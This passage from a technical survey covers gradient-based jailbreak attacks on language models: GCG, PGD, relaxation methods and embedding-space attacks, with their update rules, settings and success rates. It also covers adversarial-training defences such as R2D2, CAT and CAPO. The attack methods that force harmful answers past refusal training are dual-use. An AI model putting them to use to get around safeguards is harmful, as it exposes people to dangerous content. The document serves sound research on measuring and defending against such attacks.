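| GCG | 88% | 99% | 57% | 56% | 84% |

GCG and AutoPrompt made the same number of exact evaluations, so the gap between them comes from how they choose candidates. AutoPrompt chooses one slot before testing whether any swap there will help. This made little difference on the instructions tested on Vicuna but a large difference on the exact strings.

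PEZ had several disadvantages. It adds up gradients that describe small movements around a token, but even the nearest other token is usually far away. It also doesn't check whether each new token is better than the one it replaces. Its original tasks were more forgiving, because a prompt that matches a picture fairly well still produces a similar picture, while a harmful string counts only if every token is right.

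PEZ also used much less computation than GCG. Zou and colleagues optimised 16 PEZ texts at once and kept the best. Over 500 steps, that comes to 8,000 evaluations, compared with 256,000 for GCG. The table therefore can't show how PEZ would have done with the same amount of computation.

GCG also misses solutions, as its own results on Llama 2 show. A single suffix worked on 84% of instructions it had not been optimised for, but separate searches for individual instructions succeeded on only 56%. The two sets of instructions differ, though probably not enough to explain the gap. A working 20-token suffix probably existed for many of the instructions on which the individual search failed, so even GCG's 56% understated how vulnerable the model was.

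### Optimising weights over the vocabulary

GBDA's basic idea was better than its results suggested. Geisler and colleagues kept the weights over the vocabulary but dropped the random noise, and optimised the weights with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on image classifiers. For each slot, the attack stores one weight per vocabulary token. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. A slot holds a single real token when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

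A gradient step usually breaks these rules, so PGD then moves the weights to the nearest valid set by subtracting the same number from every weight and replacing negative results with zero. For example, if a step produces weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, PGD subtracts 0.15 and gets 0.65, 0.35 and 0. This operation, called simplex projection, removes most of the vocabulary from consideration. In one run on Falcon 7B Instruct, this projection and the next operation together narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per slot to about 10.

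The next step, entropy projection, limits how evenly the remaining weights are spread. It uses the Gini index, 1 − Σp², which is the probability that two tokens drawn at random according to the weights p will differ. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.455 for weights of 0.65 and 0.35. If the limit is 0.3, PGD pushes these weights apart to about 0.82 and 0.18. PGD then takes the heaviest token in each slot, runs the model on the resulting text and saves the text if its loss is the lowest so far.

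The toy example shows why concentrating the weights helps. With weights of 0.29 on R, 0.48 on P and 0.24 on Q, the weighted average is (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is zero. P has the most weight, so choosing the heaviest token repeats the mistake of rounding a free vector. If one token must have at least 90% of the weight, the lowest loss is 0.49 for a mixture dominated by P and 0.26 for one dominated by Q. The best mixture then has most of its weight on Q, which is the best token. A gradient method that starts close to P may still get stuck there.

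Converting the weights into text can also change the tokens. If the search chooses two tokens that each spell part of a word, the model's software may split the typed text differently, and the attack may stop working. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which uses PGD with a different objective, describes the remedy, which is to write the tokens out as text, split the text again, and use the resulting tokens.

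Geisler and colleagues compared the methods on Vicuna after 60 seconds of computation per request. PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%. PGD needed as little as a tenth of the computation to match GCG's strength. They ran 25 PGD attacks in parallel and divided the time among them, so someone attacking a single request would see a smaller gain. Entropy projection contributed little, lowering the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078. Most of the improvement over GBDA came from the change in how PGD represents the weights.

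GBDA reached 40% in this test, whereas in the GCG comparison it had succeeded on only 4% of instructions against Vicuna. The requests and scoring differed, but Geisler and colleagues had also tried 128 configurations of GBDA before the test. An attack with poorly chosen settings can make a model look much safer than it is.

*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) returns to optimising the embeddings themselves. It adds a penalty for distance from the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, and rounds to the nearest tokens at the end. The penalty stops the vectors from drifting far outside the region where tokens lie, but it doesn't pull them towards any particular token, so the final rounding can still break the attack.

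Jacob Chacko and colleagues tested their method, regularised relaxation, on 50 requests from each of four datasets. They counted an attack as successful only if two judge models both rated the answer clearly harmful. On Llama 2, regularised relaxation succeeded on 31.5% of requests, GCG on 10%, PGD on 7%, and an ordinary embedding attack with rounding at the end on 5%. On Falcon and MPT, two other open models, regularised relaxation tied with GCG. Chacko and colleagues describe their method as two orders of magnitude faster than GCG.

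Their comparison put the other methods at a disadvantage. Every attack ran for 250 steps, half of GCG's usual number. PGD could have run many more steps in the same time as GCG, since each of its steps took about a ninetieth as long in tests by Geisler and colleagues. GCG's success rate on AdvBench was 10%, compared with 56% in the original GCG experiments on the same model and benchmark. Shorter runs and stricter judges may explain the difference, but it shows that success rates from different papers are hardly comparable.

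Exponentiated gradient descent optimises weights over the vocabulary without simplex projection. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, update each weight p(w) by multiplication:

p(w) ← p(w) · exp(−η · G(w)) / Z

Here η is the step size, G(w) is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and Z makes the new weights add up to 1. Since the exponential is always positive, no weight can become negative. In the toy example, one update with η = 0.5 changes equal weights on R, P and Q to 0.25, 0.42 and 0.33, and the loss of the mixture falls from 0.046 to 0.006. The heaviest token is P again, so this method also needs something to concentrate the weights, and Biswas and colleagues add terms to the loss to do this. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), a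 follow-up, includes a term for the difference between the weights in each slot and that slot's heaviest token.

Biswas and colleagues report that, on five open models, their method had a higher success rate than GCG, PGD and a rounded embedding attack, and that its loss levelled off within about 200 steps. They gave all methods the same number of steps, which again favours methods that use more compute per step. They also proved that their basic update converges if the steps are small enough and the loss is smooth enough. The proof doesn't cover the version they ran, which uses the Adam optimiser, and it applies to the loss of the mixture, which can be far lower than the loss of the text.

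### Where these methods stand in 2026

Researchers are still developing both approaches, often in combination. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (July 2026) introduces Soft-GCG, which replaces GCG's swaps with GBDA-style noisy weights to save time. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (May 2026) keeps GCG's exact evaluations but predicts the gradient from the model's hidden states to avoid the backward pass. With 512 candidates per step, one backward pass is a tiny part of the computation, so avoiding it should help mainly in searches that use fewer candidates.

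*Claudini* (2026) provides the broadest comparison on equal terms. It gave 33 published methods the same amount of computation to find a 15-token suffix that makes a model produce 10 randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the remaining loss for some of them, on two of the five models and on average. I-GCG-LSGM, a variant of GCG that rescales gradients inside the network, had the lowest average loss. ADC is a relaxation method from 2024 that gradually concentrates the weights on fewer tokens.

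| Method | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Average over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.41 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG | 4.15 | 1.78 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 3.54 | 1.88 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 6.63 | 0.27 | 4.47 |
| AutoPrompt | 7.55 | 6.47 | 9.24 |
| GBDA | 12.15 | 7.08 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 10.86 | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Regularised relaxation | 13.53 | 16.03 | 16.48 |

PEZ remains far behind GCG even with equal computation, so the small number of evaluations doesn't fully explain its poor result in the 2023 comparison. The losses appear to be averages per target token. If so, a model that gave all 32,000 of Llama 2's tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4, slightly lower than PEZ's on Llama 2. GCG, PGD and ADC perform about equally on average, but ADC is by far the best of the three on Gemma 2 2B and by far the worst on Llama 2. An evaluator who ran only one of them could therefore easily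 pick the wrong one for the model being tested.

Tuning mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. After 100 trials of automatic tuning, GCG's average loss fell from 4.43 to 3.26, level with the best untuned method. The same procedure raised ADC's average loss from 4.47 to 6.03, because the settings were tuned on one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and did not suit some of the others. But an AI agent that rewrote and retested the published algorithms developed an attack from ADC that reached an average loss of 1.85.

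A method that ranks poorly in this test may still be good at jailbreaks. *Claudini* removed the components that some methods use specifically to overcome refusals, such as the extra weight PGD gives to the first token of the answer. Random targets are also harder to force than an affirmative opening, since many texts may stop a model from refusing but few will make it produce ten unrelated tokens. This may be why regularised relaxation did well in its developers' tests and badly here.

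When a text attack fails and an embedding attack succeeds, either no suitable text exists or the search missed it. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (November 2026) gives an example of this ambiguity with a harmless goal, making a model answer in German. Replacing the 20-token suffix from a GCG-style search with 20 free vectors produced much higher success rates, 96.7% on Gemma 2 2B and 93.3% on Qwen3 1.7B. The researchers conclude that the token search is a limitation, but the result would be the same if no 20-token text could do as well.

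*Claudini*'s task avoids this ambiguity because a solution should exist for every target. The 15 available tokens can hold the 10 target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. None of the published methods took advantage of this, but one of the AI agents included the target in the starting text of its search and reached a loss of 0.04 on Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 7.62 for GCG. The researchers excluded this shortcut from their main comparison because it doesn't improve the search itself.

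## Running an attack on the embeddings directly

An attack that optimises vectors doesn't have to find real tokens, so it can't fail for lack of a suitable text. It can still fail because of how the evaluator sets it up, which involves deciding where the free vectors go, how far they may move, which layer they enter, how many requests they must work on, and how to optimise them.

### Adding vectors or changing the request

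The evaluator can append a soft prompt, which is a sequence of n new vectors e, to the request's embeddings E(x). The network's input is then E(x) ‖ e, where ‖ joins the two sequences. Alternatively, the evaluator can add a change δ to the request's embeddings, so that the input is E(x) + δ. A soft prompt gives the attacker n vectors to optimise whatever the request, while the number of vectors in δ grows with the request's length.

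In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues optimised either a fixed set of filler positions or the whole prompt. By 2024 they had stopped altering the request, because doing so risked overfitting the attack and lowering the quality of the text. Only the request's embeddings contain what the user asked, and the token-forcing loss does nothing to preserve them.

An attack can work without a request. *Continuous Embedding Attacks via Clipped Inputs in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2024) started from random tokens or random vectors and optimised an input that contained no question. Llama 7B still produced the target opening and often continued with relevant text. In that case the topic comes from the target answer, which the attacker wrote, so an evaluator who wants to know how a model responds to a particular request should keep the request intact.

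### Limiting the attack

The evaluator bounds the attack by choosing a perturbation radius epsilon and, after each step, shortening any change longer than epsilon to that length. Suppose the attack moves the toy model's filler token from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4), a change of length 0.57. With a radius of 0.3, the evaluator shortens the change to 0.3, which puts the vector at (0.79, 0.21). The loss there is 1.53, compared with 1.02 at (0.6, 0.4), and is the lowest within 0.3 of (1, 0).

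Schwinn and colleagues set no bound on how far the attack could move the embeddings, because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour. Ranking models requires some limit, but limiting the distance doesn't always work. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* compared the vectors from successful unlimited attacks with their starting points and found that their length and direction had barely changed. A distance limit tight enough to weaken these attacks would therefore have allowed almost no movement.

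The paper limited the number of coordinates under attack. It also set every gradient entry below a threshold to zero (2 × 10⁻⁶ for Gemma 2 9B), because the attack nearly always succeeded without this step. The threshold makes the results harder to interpret, because a defence that only shrank the gradients would push more entries below it and stop the attack, even though an optimiser that ignores the size of the gradient could still succeed.

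### Choosing a layer

The evaluator can also attack the hidden states, as Casper and colleagues propose for failures with unknown triggers. An attack on the embeddings is simpler for testing resistance to unusual inputs, because the evaluator doesn't have to choose a layer. Che and colleagues used both kinds of attack to evaluate Llama 3 8B models.

The "multi-layer attack" of Schwinn and colleagues optimises the input as usual but decodes text from the inner layers as well as the last one. They used it to look for facts that a model was supposed to have forgotten.

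### One request or many

An individual attack finds separate vectors for each request x with target answer y:

minimise L(E(x) ‖ e, y) over e

A universal attack finds one set of vectors that lowers the average loss over N requests:

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ L(E(xᵢ) ‖ e, yᵢ) over e

An individual attack can test whether a model can be made to give a particular answer. But if an evaluator optimises the vectors until the model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the answer may come from the vectors rather than from knowledge stored in the model. Che and colleagues therefore used only universal attacks. One set of vectors that improves the answers to many questions, including new ones, can't contain each answer, so some of the knowledge must come from the model.

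### The signed-gradient update

Schwinn and colleagues change all the attack vectors at once, using the update

e(t+1) = e(t) − α · sign(∇L)

where t counts the steps and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attack vectors. This is the projected gradient descent step used on images, but with a minus sign and without the projection. (The formula in the 2023 paper has a plus sign, which would raise the loss.) A coordinate with a gradient of 5 and one with a gradient of 0.005 both move by exactly the step size α.

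In the toy model, the filler's embedding starts at (1, 0), where the gradient is (1.76, −1.76) and the loss is 2.23. Its sign is (1, −1). With α = 0.4, the first step leads to

(1, 0) − 0.4 · (1, −1) = (0.6, 0.4)

The probability of "Sure" rises from 0.119 to 0.401, and the loss falls to 1.02.

They also tried four alternatives: plain gradient descent, gradient descent with the gradient divided by its length, gradient descent with momentum (which carries over part of the previous steps), and Adam, which adapts the step size for each coordinate. They chose the signed version because it was the most stable, but published no figures for the comparison. In 2023 they had explained that taking the sign makes the attack independent of the gradient's size. Attacks that didn't take the sign still succeeded, but needed about ten times as many steps.

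Because of this independence, the signed update keeps moving the vector away from its starting point by the full step size even when the loss can barely fall any further. After five signed steps, the toy vector is at (−1, 2), where "Sure" has a probability of 0.998 and the loss can fall by less than 0.003 more. The gradient has shrunk to about (0.005, −0.005), so a plain gradient step would move each coordinate by only 0.002, while the signed update moves each by another 0.4.

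### Step size, starting point and stopping

Schwinn and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 for 200 steps. Each step changes every coordinate by this small amount, so in a model with 3,584 coordinates per embedding, such as Gemma 2 9B, one step moves a vector a Euclidean distance of about 0.06.

They started from the embeddings of a repeated character and found that the starting point made little difference on most models. But on models protected by circuit breakers, this start often made the model repeat the same character in its answer, and starting from an ordinary sentence worked better. The clipping paper found that starting from vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which ignores the scale of the model's embeddings, could lead to nonsensical output. It instead drew each coordinate from a distribution with the same mean and spread as that coordinate has across the vocabulary.

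The evaluator can run a fixed number of steps and test the final vectors, stop at the first success, or test the vectors at intervals and keep every answer. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) used this attack as a baseline for its own, with up to 300 steps and early stopping to save time. Schwinn and colleagues tested the vectors every tenth step and got 20 answers per request.

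### Three ways to count a success

These 20 answers can produce quite different success rates. Schwinn and colleagues used three measures:

- The *cumulative success rate* is the share of requests for which at least one answer collected during the attack counts as a success.
- The *first affirmative response* rate considers only the answer at the first step where the target opening appears. They used it for individual attacks.
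- The *last attack* rate considers only the answers produced with the final vectors. They used it for universal attacks.

They tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard on the 520 instructions in AdvBench, with 1, 5 or 20 attack vectors. They counted an answer as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "Sorry". The Llama 2 results are the most informative. The Mistral version they list is a base model without refusal training, and LlamaGuard is built to classify conversations rather than take part in them.

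The table gives the results for Llama 2 and Vicuna when they optimised and tested the vectors on the same requests.

| Model | Attack | Measure | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | individual | cumulative | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | individual | first affirmative response | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama 2 | universal | cumulative | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
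| Llama 2 | universal | last attack | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Vicuna | individual | cumulative | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Vicuna | individual | first affirmative response | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna | universal | cumulative | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Vicuna | universal | last attack | 85.4% | 87.1% | 71.2% |

Individual attacks had a cumulative success rate of 100% on every model except Vicuna when using the best number of vectors for each model. Vicuna's highest rate was 99.4%, with one vector. On Llama 2, the rate with 20 vectors drops from 100% to 68.5% if only the first affirmative response counts. So for nearly a third of the requests, the first response with the desired opening failed, but a response from another step succeeded.

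Schwinn and colleagues defend the cumulative measure by arguing that a model should not reveal harmful information even if someone asks repeatedly. This is reasonable for open-weight models, whose users can try as often as they like. But repeated testing gives the judge more chances to score an answer wrongly. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, its errors were independent, and each request produced 20 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 64% of requests.

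Prefilling may also have contributed. They describe generating 100 tokens after the request, the attack vectors and the target. If the target opening was supplied in every test, some answers may have passed because the model was continuing an opening it would not have written itself.

### Unseen requests

To see whether universal attacks generalise, Schwinn and colleagues optimised the vectors on a quarter of AdvBench and tested them on the rest. The cumulative success rate on Llama 2 was 98.5% with one vector, 100% with five and 99.0% with 20. The final vectors did worse than those from earlier steps, at 89.7%, 89.0% and 66.9%, so an evaluator who kept only the final ones would have underestimated the attack.

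The unseen requests weren't entirely new, however, because AdvBench contains several near-copies of the same requests. Every target answer also began in much the same way. In the revised paper, Schwinn and colleagues switched to HarmBench and its judge model. They optimised the universal attack on half of the requests, and it succeeded on 91.6% of the other half against Llama 2.

In the same version, individual attacks reached a cumulative success rate of 100% on all the models tested, including the much larger Llama 3 70B. On the five models with reported running times, an embedding attack took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds on average, while GCG took more than 1,300 seconds.

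### Comparison with fine-tuning

To compare the attack with fine-tuning, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations from a dataset Anthropic published. They used QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the model's weights and training only a small set of additional ones. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the AdvBench requests reserved for testing. A universal attack optimised on the other 130 requests matched this rate after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90.

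The attack also needed less memory, though it is unclear whether the reported 25% is the amount saved or the amount still needed. It needs no examples of harmful answers, only requests and affirmative openings. Individual attacks were faster still, producing the target opening after nine steps on average.

The advantage in compute is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because a fine-tuning step and an attack step may process different numbers of examples, and the paper doesn't report the total computation for either. It also compares the attack with only one fine-tuning setup. In the revised version, the universal attack matches fine-tuning after nine steps instead of 30. But the rate for fine-tuning is still 88.8%, even though the requests and the scoring method both changed, so it may have been carried over from the earlier version.

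The attack does not change the model's weights. Removing the vectors restores the original model, so an evaluator can use one copy for many tests.

### When the attack overfits

An embedding attack overfits when it keeps making the target opening more likely while the text that follows gets worse. The loss covers only the tokens of the opening, but the attack vectors remain in the input while the model generates the rest. If those vectors are far from any the model processed in training, they can disrupt the later text. This would explain the repeated phrases that Schwinn and colleagues observed in 2023.

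Several results fit this explanation. On Vicuna, the last-attack rate fell from 87.1% to 71.2% when the number of vectors rose from 5 to 20, although more vectors make the opening easier to force. On Llama 2, the cumulative rate was 99.6% for a single universal vector and 89.4% for single vectors optimised for each request. The universal vector probably didn't fit any one opening too closely because it had to work on many requests. In the revised paper's tests on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, larger perturbations went with poorer text and fewer correct answers.

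Schwinn and colleagues checked the quality of the text using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. Fluent text usually has low perplexity. Answers produced under attack had lower perplexity than ordinary answers on every model. But a phrase repeated over and over is also easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't rule out repetition. For the same reason, their 2023 suggestion of adding a perplexity penalty to the attack might not stop the repetition.

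The clipping paper measured overfitting more directly. An answer counted as a success only if it began with the target, contained no refusal phrases, and had no more than 50% repeated tokens after the target. With 100 random starting vectors and no clipping, the success rate on Llama 7B fell from 72% after 100 steps to 18% after 1,000.

To prevent this, the paper's attack keeps each coordinate within k standard deviations of its mean across the model's vocabulary. After every step, it moves any coordinate outside this range to the nearest limit. For example, if a coordinate has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, then k = 5 allows values from −0.09 to 0.11, and a value of 0.15 becomes 0.11. The limits are the same wherever the attack starts, whereas a perturbation radius is measured from the starting point.

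| Input vectors | Clipping | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | k = 5 | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | k = 20 | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | none | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 40 | k = 5 | 82% | 87% | 83% |
| 100 | none | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | k = 5 | 70% | 58% | 60% |

For the rows with 40 and 100 vectors, half of the input started as random tokens and half as random vectors. Clipping at k = 5 prevented most of the decline for these longer inputs, but it made the single-vector attack much less effective, because a single vector has to move further to have the same effect. An evaluator who clipped a single-vector attack at k = 5 would have measured a success rate of 8% on a model that the attack could break 95% of the time. Testing the vectors at intervals is safer because it doesn't restrict the search and still catches good answers before the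 attack overfits.

### Results on newer models

The settings of an embedding attack still strongly affect its results on models released in 2024. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) attacked Llama 3 8B with six configurations. With no added defence, the success rate ranged from 54% to 98% across configurations, and it was 100% when they took the most harmful of the six answers to each request.

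The configuration could also reverse the ranking of circuit breakers and RepBend, two defences that alter the model's internal states. Under one configuration, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers. Under another, it succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. There were only 41 requests, so 2% is a single success, but a researcher who used only one configuration could have concluded that either defence was stronger. When the same judge scored the most harmful of the six answers to each request, the success rates were 39% for RepBend and 29% for circuit breakers.

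*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* attacked the request's own embeddings for 500 steps, using the first 16 tokens of a harmful answer as the target. When every coordinate was under attack, the attack succeeded 95.3% of the time on the ordinary Gemma 2 9B and 93.8% on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's strongest defence reduced these rates to 49.2% and 28.1%. The reduced rates depend on the gradient threshold, so they don't show how the defended models would fare against an unlimited attack.

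## Training a model against embedding attacks

An embedding attack takes about a second, so a developer can run a new one on every harmful request in the training data and teach the model to refuse while under attack. The first successful method of this kind for language models used an attack that searches for text, although such attacks are much slower.

### The min-max problem

Adversarial training consists of two nested problems. For an image classifier, Mądry and colleagues wrote them as

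minimise (1/N) Σᵢ max ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) over the weights θ

where ℓ is the classifier's loss on the correct label yᵢ, and the maximum ranges over all permitted changes δᵢ to the image xᵢ. The attack solves the inner problem approximately, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the attacked images. The developer repeats both steps with the updated weights, so the model always faces attacks on its current weaknesses.

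Raising the loss on the correct label is enough to fool a classifier, because the network must then output another label from a fixed list. But a language model that stops refusing might only produce gibberish, so the attack lowers the token-forcing loss on a particular harmful answer ŷ. Training on the attacked request then uses a "toward" loss to make a safe answer y more likely and an "away" loss to make ŷ less likely.

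In the toy model from the earlier sections, suppose training can only add a constant c to the score of "Sorry", and the attacker can move the filler's embedding by at most 0.3. Ordinary refusal training with c = 2.60 reduces the probability of "Sure" to 1% on the unchanged prompt, but the attacker can still raise it to 2.3%. Adversarial training reduces it to 1% at the attacker's best point, which requires c = 3.44. For the token "blue", which lies far outside the permitted range, the probability of "Sure" also falls, from 98% to 80% after ordinary training and to 64% after adversarial training.

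The same constant also makes the model refuse harmless requests. If the model gives "Sorry" a score of 0 and "Sure" a score of 2 for such a request, c = 3.44 raises the probability of a refusal from 12% to 81%. Developers usually add a third loss term that trains the model to keep answering ordinary requests.

### Training against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues introduced R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, together with HarmBench. They chose GCG as the training attack because it was the most effective one against robust models such as Llama 2. But GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack text for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a data-centre GPU. R2D2 avoids starting from scratch by keeping a pool of 180 attack texts and improving them gradually as the model changes:

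1. Draw eight texts from the pool, each with its own target answer.
2. Improve each text with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Compute the toward loss on a fixed refusal, the away loss on the target answer, and the usual training loss on harmless conversations.
4. Update the model's weights to lower the sum of the three.
5. After every 50 updates, reset 20% of the pool so that the texts stay varied.

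Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B for 500 updates, which took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks that don't resemble GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's reply and revises its attempt. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train against several different attacks. R2D2 also makes the model refuse many harmless requests.

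### Training inside a small ball

Xhonneux and colleagues replaced GCG with an embedding attack. Their method CAT, for continuous adversarial training, adds a separate change δᵢ to the embedding of each token in the request and keeps its length within a radius ε. The attack takes ten signed-gradient steps towards the harmful answer. The model then trains on

L = −0.5 · log p(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

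where x + δ stands for the request with its embeddings changed. The first term is the toward loss, whose safe answer is always the same one-sentence refusal. The second is the away loss. The third is the utility loss, computed on conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ) from UltraChat, a set of ordinary chats. For each harmful request there are seven harmless conversations.

The away loss has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability keeps falling as the probability approaches zero. In early experiments this loss tended to dominate training, and models with an extreme away loss generally stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a threshold, usually −5 (a probability of about 0.7%), below which the away loss has almost no effect. The toward loss has a threshold of 0.5 (a probability of about 61%).

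R2D2's away loss, −log(1 − p(ŷ)), can't fall below zero, so it doesn't have this problem. But it barely changes once the harmful answer is already unlikely. If the probability of that answer falls from 1% to 0.9%, this loss drops by only 0.001, whereas log p(ŷ) drops by 0.105. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's loss with embedding attacks and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful.

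The radius, as a fraction of the average embedding length, was 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, and 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, a chat model derived from Mistral. For Gemma 2B and Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the paper's text gives 0.1, but its list of CAT settings gives 0.3. In the more recent models that Jia and colleagues measured, even 0.3 is about half the distance from most tokens to the nearest other token.

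CAPO, the second method, does without the harmless conversations. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original, p₀, through the quantity

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

and minimises (h − 1/(2β))². (The published equation has an extra minus sign, which would make training maximise this.) The squared form comes from IPO, a method of preference alignment. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. If the original model considered the refusal 100 times as likely as the harmful answer, CAPO trains the new model to consider it about 740 times as likely, even under attack. Going further raises the loss again. This discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything, which is why CAPO can omit the utility data.

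The frozen copy receives the request without the attack. When Xhonneux and colleagues also attacked the copy's input in a related method, DPO, training became unstable. They suspect that the copy's probabilities on the unattacked request are roughly those a good model should have.

### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the trained models with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that evolves jailbreak prompts. The table shows each attack's success rate on 40 HarmBench requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

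| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none added | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | none added | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | none added | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
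| Zephyr 7B | none added | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | none added | 42.5% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper's table labels the defended Zephyr model CAPO, but its text describes the same results as CAT.)

Training on tiny changes to embeddings made GCG much less successful on every model, even though GCG's suffixes lie far outside the range of those changes. PAIR was harder to stop: it still succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Mistral trained with CAT, and its success rate on Phi-3-mini was the same with or without CAT. PAIR rewrites the whole request in ordinary language, whereas the training attack always starts from the original wording.

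The PAIR results for Zephyr are less reliable than the table suggests. The table lists a 60% success rate against R2D2, but the paper's text says 40%. When *MixAT* tested the published versions of CAT and R2D2, also on 40 HarmBench requests, PAIR succeeded on 42.5% against CAT and 7.5% against R2D2, reversing the ranking. GCG's success against the two models was the same in both papers. PAIR's success depends on which model writes the jailbreaks and how many attempts it gets, so a developer shouldn't choose between defences based on one PAIR evaluation.

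To test whether the attacks caused the improvement, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the same preference loss but without attacks. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-mini, a difference of one request in each case. Training with attacks had lowered it by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-mini. On Gemma, training with a single attack step equal in size to the radius lowered it by 62.5 points, although the model lost slightly more of its general ability than with ten steps.

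### How much cheaper the training is

R2D2 takes five GCG steps each time it updates an attack text. Each step needs one forward pass to compute the gradient, 512 more to test candidates, and one backward pass, so an update takes 5 × 513 + 5 = 2,570 passes. CAT and CAPO use 20 passes, ten forward and ten backward, so R2D2 uses 128.5 times as many.

To get the cost of a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues add the passes for the loss itself. Suppose each update uses u harmless conversations and a harmful requests, and the attack on each request takes F forward and B backward passes. The toward and away losses need one pass each per harmful request, so the total is

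updates × [2(u + 2a) + a(F + B)]

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Harmless conversations per update (u) | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Harmful requests per update (a) | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Attack passes per request (F + B) | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

CAPO therefore needs about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer. CAPO runs for fewer updates than CAT but needs more passes, because it attacks all 64 examples in a batch, while CAT attacks only eight.

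The R2D2 column uses the settings in R2D2's published code. The original paper gives 500 updates with eight attack texts each, which would reduce the attack passes to about 10 million. CAPO's advantage would then fall to a factor of about 19 and CAT's to about 44. The reported run took 128 GPU-hours, which fits the code better. If GCG needs 20 minutes for its usual 500 steps, the settings in the code would take about 213 GPU-hours and those in the paper about 13.

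CAT uses 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but its savings in time and money are smaller. *MixAT* reports that CAT took six hours and 40 minutes on two A100s for Zephyr, or 13.3 GPU-hours, about a tenth of R2D2's 128. It estimates the costs at $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. One likely reason the savings are smaller is that a GPU can process many GCG candidates at once, so each of R2D2's passes takes less time.

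### Attacking the hidden states

Latent adversarial training perturbs the hidden states inside the network instead of the embeddings at its input. Let f be the layers before the attack and g the layers after it, so that the unattacked model computes g(f(x)). The version by Casper and colleagues is untargeted. It looks for the change δ that makes the desired answer y least likely:

maximise −log p(y | g(f(x) + δ)) over δ

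This doesn't require any example of what the model might do wrong, which suits hidden triggers that nobody knows about.

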